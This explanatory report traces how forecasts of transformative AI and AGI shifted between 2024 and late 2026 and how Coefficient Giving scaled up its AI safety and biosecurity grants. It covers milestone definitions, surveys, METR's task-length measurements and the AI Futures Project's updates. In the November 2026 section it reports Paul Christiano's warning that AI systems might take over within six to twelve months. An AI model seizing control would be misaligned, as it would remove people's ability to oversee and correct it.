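# Why forecasters and funders now expect transformative AI sooner, and what evidence moved them

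## What "transformative AI" means and how its arrival is forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. When it might arrive matters to governments and to the philanthropic funders who pay for work on AI's risks, because a plan that suits an arrival in 2028 may not suit one in 2045. Since 2024, many forecasters and at least one large funder have moved their dates earlier. Judging whether they had good reason requires knowing what each forecast means, because two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may be referring to different kinds of AI and may disagree about how likely it is to arrive by then.

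### The milestones

Most forecasters start from a definition by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It lists several ways AI could qualify. AI could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of all wages, at about the cost of a human worker. Or AI could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for example as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

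Transformative AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which is a bigger change than most readers picture. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. People who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much more modest.

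The definition of transformative AI is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four versions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) deliberately accepts the vagueness. With a precise test, such as whether AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters end up arguing about the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for legal reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Forecasters would also have to predict how passing the test relates to the upheaval that people are planning for.

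Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, but definitions differ widely on how much work that includes. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

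Because of this confusion, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly stopped using the term and defined narrower milestones. The table lists three of them from easiest to hardest, with the plain meaning of each and its test from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The short wording for the Automated Coder comes from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). "Compute" means computing power.

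| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's compute, AI alone codes as productively as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all of AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete | Using 1% of the compute, AI matches the research taste of a staff who are all as skilled as the best researcher; it must also be an Automated Coder |
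| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of cognitive work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

"Research taste" is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. By definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so it cannot arrive before one. The group expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI to come later still, though the definitions don't require this, and it calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

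AGI has no fixed place in this order. When the AI Futures Project uses the term in its forecasts, it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the hardest of the three to reach. A definition that only required AI to match ordinary professionals at most cognitive work would be easier to meet.

Transformative AI is harder to date because it is defined by its effects. Karnofsky thought it mostly less demanding than AGI. He thought a system that was superb at generating hypotheses and designing experiments, but poor at much else, might speed up technology enough to count. But the effects also have to happen, and that can take time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when society measurably changes. In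 American manufacturing, productivity gains took two to four decades to show across the sector after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI could be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### How the models improved

Part of the progress toward these milestones comes from training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. For leading models it has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Better algorithms also contribute, because they produce the same ability with less calculation. Forecasters multiply the two gains together and call the product effective compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a long series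 of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that can be tested, because a computer can mark huge numbers of attempts without human help. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested in late 2025 that scores on many tests had risen faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding this kind of training. If so, the speedup should fade, because reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the rest of training once it uses most of the compute.

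### Why one year is a poor summary

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. People usually quote its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. Transformative AI cannot arrive before today but could take a century, so these distributions have a long right tail, and the mode, the single most likely year, tends to be earlier than the median.

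Kokotajlo's distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as reproduced by Ord, is very wide, even though he is known for short timelines. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that several newspapers compared the group's old modal year with newer figures based on medians, which makes any delay look longer than it was.

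Medians can mislead even when everybody uses them correctly, because they don't show how the probability is spread on either side. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, each year from mid-2027 to mid-2032 carries eight percentage points, and each year from then until 2085 carries only about three-quarters of a point.

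A hypothetical colleague slightly more doubtful than Lifland might move three percentage points of probability from the years before 2030 to the years after 2085. Another, slightly more confident than Lifland, might do the reverse.

| Forecaster | Chance of arrival by the start of 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful colleague | 27% | mid-2036 |
| Lifland's figures | 30% | mid-2032 |
| Confident colleague | 33% | early 2032 |

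By mid-2032 the doubtful colleague's curve has reached only 47%, and at three-quarters of a point a year it takes almost four more years to reach 50%. If news persuaded this colleague to agree with Lifland, their median would move about four years earlier, even though their probability of arrival by 2030 had barely changed. The same change in probability would move Lifland's own median by less than five months. Drawing the curves as straight lines exaggerates the contrast, because a realistic curve flattens gradually, but the effect occurs wherever a median sits on the flat part of a curve. When a forecaster with long timelines announces a big shift, it helps to check how much their probability of arrival by a fixed date has changed.

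### Who makes the forecasts

AGI has never arrived, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. Forecasters have different kinds of partial knowledge, each with its own faults.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which RAND still treated as the latest large survey in early 2026. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the answers should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

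The format of the question also affected the answers. People who named a year for each of several given probabilities put the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for several fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap between tasks and occupations. Karnofsky complained in 2016 that survey respondents answer off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts, and these results seem to fit that description well. A shift between rounds that use the same wording is probably more informative than any year the respondents name.

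Expert panels question the same people repeatedly. The largest one here is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and can compare each person's answers over months. The format leads to some awkward questions. For example, members forecast AGI's arrival by predicting whether most of the panel will one day agree that it has arrived. This kind of wording is easy to misreport, and the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel's early results, after a critic showed that the announcement had misreported it. The panel's forecasts can also date quickly. In spring 2026, before the survey had closed, an AI model came close to the experts' median end-of-year forecast on a test of long software tasks.

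Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that many of them know little about AI, and that skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to something radically new. Some superforecasting teams, such as Samotsvety, follow AI closely and expect AGI sooner, but the people who join these teams already think AI is very important.

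Question platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who chooses to submit one, which again favours enthusiasts. They also need an exact rule for deciding when a question has been answered. Metaculus's main AGI question has four conditions. 80,000 Hours considers them too strict because they include robotics, which lags behind, and too lax because they leave out long independent projects and original scientific insight. An AI could therefore meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the need for a checkable target makes platform forecasts earlier, because a narrow target is easier to meet.

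Specialist modellers, such as the AI Futures Project and the research group Epoch AI, write their assumptions as equations that others can inspect and alter. Only some of the inputs to the AI Futures Project's model are based on data, and its builders call the rest intuitive guesses. In December 2025 they moved the model's date for full coding automation about three to five years later, mostly because they had improved how it handles AI's contribution to AI research. This correction changed their views more than the new evidence from the preceding months had. A forecast that can move this far without much new evidence warrants some caution, though readers could see what caused the change.

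The leaders of AI companies see systems that nobody outside their companies has used, and 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. But they need to raise money, they probably wouldn't run such companies if they thought AGI was far off, and they seldom define what they are predicting. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than these leaders expect, but maybe by only a few years.

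### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many of these forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues told people who answered the all-tasks question to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Until its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed that there would be none. The project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down.

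The group considers this more informative than a guess at how likely various slowdowns are. That is reasonable, especially for officials deciding whether to slow AI down, who need to know what happens if they do nothing. But the resulting date assumes no such slowdown, so it does not predict when the milestone will actually arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance that governments or companies delay the milestone past 2030. The overall chance of arrival by 2030 is then 80% of 50%, or 40%.

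LEAP's AGI dates carry a different condition, that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. Under the same condition, the experts' upper estimate was a 75% chance by 2065. Linear interpolation between those years puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

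## How forecasts moved between 2024 and late 2026

Most forecasters shortened their timelines until early 2025, then lengthened them for the rest of that year. They have shortened them again since December 2025, most sharply in November 2026.

### The first shortening, up to early 2025

Forecast dates had been moving earlier for years. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI 50 years away. Grace and colleagues survey AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. In 2022 the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the autumn 2023 survey, that date was 2047. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that ChatGPT had surprised the researchers as much as it surprised everyone else. In 2023 the Samotsvety superforecasters also expected AGI considerably earlier than they had the year before, giving it about a 28%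 chance by 2030.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, prompted another round of earlier forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025. 80,000 Hours (2026) collected company leaders' statements from that period. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but gave no date. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two to three years.

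Anthropic made its forecast official in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, knew of no other AI company with an official timeline. He explained why he doubted Anthropic's in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* One commenter on the forum version of *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast something very like AGI in two to three years, and that 20 months later his forecast was still two to three years.

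Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for AGI, which the group defines as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of that year, 2032 in December and 2031 in April 2025. His reasons, which the AI Futures Project has published, vary in quality. In December 2024 he was responding to early results from the group's own model and to AI scores on a test of research engineering, which were higher than he would have guessed. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines, an influence that probably affected other forecasters too.

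His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved the other way. Kokotajlo's AGI median had been 2027 since December 2022. In February 2025 he changed it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI would still have several gaps to close after it mastered the benchmarks. So when the group published *AI 2027* that April, his median was already later than the year in the title. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

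### The lengthening of 2025

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in August 2025 despite a year of fast progress. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time. That length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and roughly 210 days over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought a much bigger jump, to eight-hour tasks, was plausible, and it had not happened. He also suspected that the faster trend might reflect a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3.

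Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cut its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Its estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from about 50% to 45%, so the median date hardly moved. It said the forecast would be proved wrong if AI could manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks AI can complete to double every 96 days, about twice as fast as the long-run trend. It gave that a 25% chance, and expected the step from there to full automation to take well over a year.

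The AI Futures Project's forecasters lengthened their timelines in the same months. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025. He said in November that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the group's scenario, and by January 2026 his median was December 2030. Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after the group corrected its old model and after evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. It moved to 2035 in November because of intermediate results from the new model. So a good part of his four-year shift came from better modelling.

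On Metaculus, the median forecast for the main AGI question moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. 80,000 Hours attributes the general change of mood to several disappointments. Researchers had hoped that training on checkable problems would also make models good at messy tasks such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models appeared to come from longer thinking time, which companies could not keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips. Impressive demonstrations were also not turning into much useful work.

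A platform's median can change because different people are answering, so it helps to follow individuals. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a group that includes Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Hassabis and Amodei, and includes Metaculus for comparison. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the group moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu, a well-known advocate of longer timelines, was an exception. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved earlier. Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were among those who moved later.

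FutureSearch acknowledges the tracker's weaknesses. The tracker is meant to compare forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, but some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely. It also rounds the date of each forecast to one of four points. And it covers only people who have published at least two precise forecasts, a group unlikely to be typical of AI researchers. Still, the direction in which forecasts moved in 2025 is clear enough that these problems probably don't explain it.

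### The second shortening, from December 2025

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded an explanation of the longer timelines on 29 January 2026. By February he had to add a note that timelines were shortening again. The main cause was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that many programmers tried over the winter through the coding tool Claude Code. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 dismissed AI agents as "slop" that would need another decade of work. Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

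In the February note, Wiblin guessed that the swing from urgency in early 2025 to calm by October had gone too far, and that the swing back to urgency was probably going too far as well. He couldn't tell whether the technology was improving faster or whether steady progress had made the models good enough to be worth using. The second would cause just as much excitement but justify a much smaller change in forecast dates.

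The AI Futures Project changed its dates in April. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI came forward by about a year and a half as well, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons:

- New models had continued the fast trend in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, where both had previously assumed 5.5.
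- Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the bar. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and now thought one-year tasks would do.
- Coding agents had become far more useful and popular, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year.
- Some AI company researchers whom the group respects kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than the group did. The forecasters gave this only a little weight.

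Lowering the bar is a different sort of reason from the others, because it is a judgement about what the milestone requires and not a measurement of progress. If the task length doubles every four months, cutting the requirement from three years to one saves a little over six months. On that simple reckoning, something like a third of Kokotajlo's shift came from the lower bar. (The group's full model doesn't assume steady doubling, so the true share may differ.)

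Greenblatt also reversed himself in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, though he described his estimates as unstable. His main evidence was much faster progress in some areas and AI completing very large software tasks when the results were easy and cheap to check. His new figure is slightly higher than the 25% he held at the start of 2025, before he lowered it to about 15%.

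FutureSearch reported that by April, everyone in its tracker who had updated their forecast since January had moved to an earlier date. This leaves out anyone who saw no reason to update, so it is a little less impressive than it sounds.

The eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives a better idea of how far the change had spread. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Superforecasters, often assumed to be the more conservative group, also expected faster progress on long software tasks. They thought AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, whereas experts said 2030.

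The AGI question has no earlier answer for comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one question from the panel's first wave, in summer 2025. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down. The panel came to expect more from AI, but its views shifted far less than those of the bloggers and modellers over the same winter.

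In August the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again and described its timelines as only slightly shorter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median arrival dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, who was publishing a forecast with the group for the first time. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had each moved by about half a year. All three forecasters gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, but they differed widely on how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% sure of arrival by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

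Kokotajlo had also become more confident, because three ways of extrapolating to the milestone gave him nearly the same date. Lifland kept adding time for undiscovered mistakes, because the group's previous model had been too aggressive. The August dates were also the first based on an explicit assumption that nothing slows development down, so comparisons with earlier dates are slightly uncertain.

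### The jump in November 2026

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the speedup. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, and it surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speedup by November.

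This shift is larger than it looks because the group also changed its headline milestone. In April and August it led with the Automated Coder, and in November with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which must be able to do everything an Automated Coder can and more. Anyone who thinks the researcher will probably arrive in 2027 must therefore think the coder will probably arrive by then too. Lifland's August median for the coder was January 2030, so it must have come forward by at least two years in under three months. That is more than it moved in April, after a whole winter of news.

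The forecasters put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If Kokotajlo's estimate is near the top of that range, his median is back in 2027, where it was from late 2022 until early 2025. For Lifland, whose median was 2038 at the start of 2024, even 35% would be higher than any of his earlier estimates.

Others revised their views in the same fortnight. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been a prominent voice for longer timelines, and earlier in 2026 would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He attributes the change to three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, and also cites METR's findings. Davidson (2026),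 in *Updates from METR report*, called the report strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence that automated research would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

Christiano's warning comes from a survey of the reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agreed with the direction of the shift but thought some people were going too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many forecasters were only now catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. If he is right, forecasts jumped in November partly because METR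 could confirm from outside what forecasters had been less willing to believe from companies with an interest in claiming it.

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but withdrew some of that support on 22 November in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR's report concerns AI's effect on AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that such an AI could then quickly become expert at everything else, and Tadepalli argues that METR's measurements give them no reason to drop that doubt.

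### Which dates can be compared

The table lists the main changes. Each forecast date is a median unless the entry gives a probability or a range, and brackets show when the person or group held the view.

| Who | Milestone | Earlier view | Later view | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | None given; 80,000 Hours points to ChatGPT |
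| Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2027 (January 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) | Gaps left after benchmarks; slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) | Corrected and rebuilt model |
| Metaculus | AGI, including robotics | July 2031 (early 2025) | November 2033 (early 2026) | None given; 80,000 Hours points to limits of reasoning models |
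| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 | 15% (August 2025) | Just under 30% (2026) | AI completing very large, checkable software tasks |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (before April 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) | Faster trend in task length; Claude Opus 4.6; agreement between three methods |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 (before April 2026) | January 2030 (August 2026) | Faster trend in task length; coding agents; new methods |
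| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Probably in 2027 (November 2026) | METR's report on Anthropic |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Most of a decade away or more (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) | AI's progress on checkable problems; debates |
| Hassabis | AGI | Three to five years away (early 2025) | Two to three years away (second half of 2026) | None given |

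Some of these rows describe nearly the same thing under different names. Patel defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Greenblatt's full automation of AI research resembles the Superhuman AI Researcher. Before METR's report appeared, Greenblatt gave that milestone just under a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, which is too far below both estimates for differences in wording to explain the gap.

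Definitions also can't explain why the LEAP experts expect AGI so much later than the AI Futures Project does. On skill alone, LEAP's milestone should come first, because it requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, while the AI Futures Project's requires AI to match the very best. LEAP's cost limit and its condition that most of the panel agree could add a few years, but the experts' median is 2050, so most of the gap must be a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. However, the panel answered six months before METR's report and might answer differently now.

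The Metaculus date is harder to compare with the others because its definition of AGI includes robotics. The same problem affects the only comparison available for superforecasters that spans several years. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the Metaculus definition. LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median of 2047 if it happens, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The increase looks substantial, but the two surveys used different tests for AGI, and the absence of robotics from LEAP's test could account for some of it.

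Hassabis's forecast for AGI has narrowed, but its midpoint is still around early 2029. In early 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, which meant 2028 to early 2030. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has narrowed this to two to three years, with AGI meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Counted from the second half of 2026, that is the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029.

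## What funders changed and the reasons they gave

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2026 its chief executive and its president both wrote that they now took an early arrival of transformative AI more seriously, and the organisation expected to commit almost three times as much to AI safety as in 2025. Shorter timelines explain only part of that increase, because Coefficient Giving was also preparing for a lot of new money and increasing its giving to global health.

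### Two changes of mind

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, explained his change of mind in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026). He had spent most of his time there on global health, and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't, and he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he had. Citing Epoch AI's capability scores and METR's measurements of task length, he wrote that he now saw continued fast progress as the default. He acknowledged in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation can drive bubbles.

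Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, has led its grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity since about March 2025. In September 2026, Oehlsen wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that "my own timelines have also shortened" and gave four main reasons: rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of agentic coding, unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and day-to-day use of AI. Oehlsen also wrote that people who took short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct", but was uncertain about the projections and thought most of the organisation's work was worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

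Neither executive gave a median or a probability. Oehlsen came closest to giving a date, saying that transformative AI may arrive "within the next few years", which many experts now think possible. It is therefore hard to tell how much Coefficient Giving's leaders changed their minds. Both wrote before METR's November report on Anthropic, which persuaded many forecasters.

### Larger grants, approved faster

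Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (drawing people into the field and training them) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Oehlsen expected the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

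In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers had little spare time and he would rather help create organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. He would be unlikely to make that choice if he were convinced that transformative AI would arrive in 2027.

These totals are commitments, which may cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it approves them, the money researchers can spend in 2026 has grown less than the totals have.

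Individual grants have become much larger. Coefficient Giving's global catastrophic risks division, which covers AI and biosecurity, made most of its grants above $20 million in 2026. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as the whole AI safety portfolio received in 2024. Grantmakers have also encouraged existing grantees to ask for more money to buy more computing power and pay salaries that attract top researchers.

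Approval has become quicker. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the investigations are shorter. Oehlsen gives the example of an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the money 12 days after the first conversation.

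Coefficient Giving also launched *Project Tailwind* with Oehlsen's statement, inviting founders to start new projects on unsolved AI safety problems "that no one owns". Oehlsen thinks many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting such projects than in their current jobs.

Most of these changes would make sense for any funder with more money and too few staff. The clearest exception is a team that Claire Zabel started in 2025 to work out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The organisation's other AI teams each cover a theme and spread their grants across different possible arrival dates.

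### More money to give

Oehlsen's second reason for urgency, which doesn't depend on when AI will arrive, is that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants charities to be ready to use it well. It doesn't know how much will come or when. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Oehlsen argues that money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

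Most of the new donations would come from people who own shares in AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company went public in November 2026. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger estimated that if the owners gave away 10% a year, this would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

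The same expectation has changed Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health grants. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's 2026 recommendations, roughly in line with its past support. It raised that figure to $1 billion in July 2026, and on 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. GiveWell explained that Good Ventures had more assets and wanted to spend them faster, and that Coefficient Giving had reassessed how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations were.

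Reid (2026) announced the November commitment in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* and gave two reasons for speeding up: much more money is coming, and charities take time to grow. Neither reason is a forecast about AI. GiveWell's money for 2026 grew nearly sixfold between December and July, while the AI safety portfolio roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The comparison is rough, partly because only about $373 million of GiveWell's $1 billion had become grants by the end of November. Still, AI safety giving would probably have grown a lot in 2026 even if nobody at Coefficient Giving had changed their timeline. The size of its grants is therefore weak evidence of how far its timelines moved, and its leaders' explanations are better evidence.

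Some other donors have more to give and aren't claiming that time is short. AI workers donated $40 million to farm animal causes after a popular technology podcast (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund if stockholders approve. AI companies present such plans as a response to the disruption AI could bring to jobs (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). That reason for sharing the wealth applies whether the disruption comes in 2028 or 2040.

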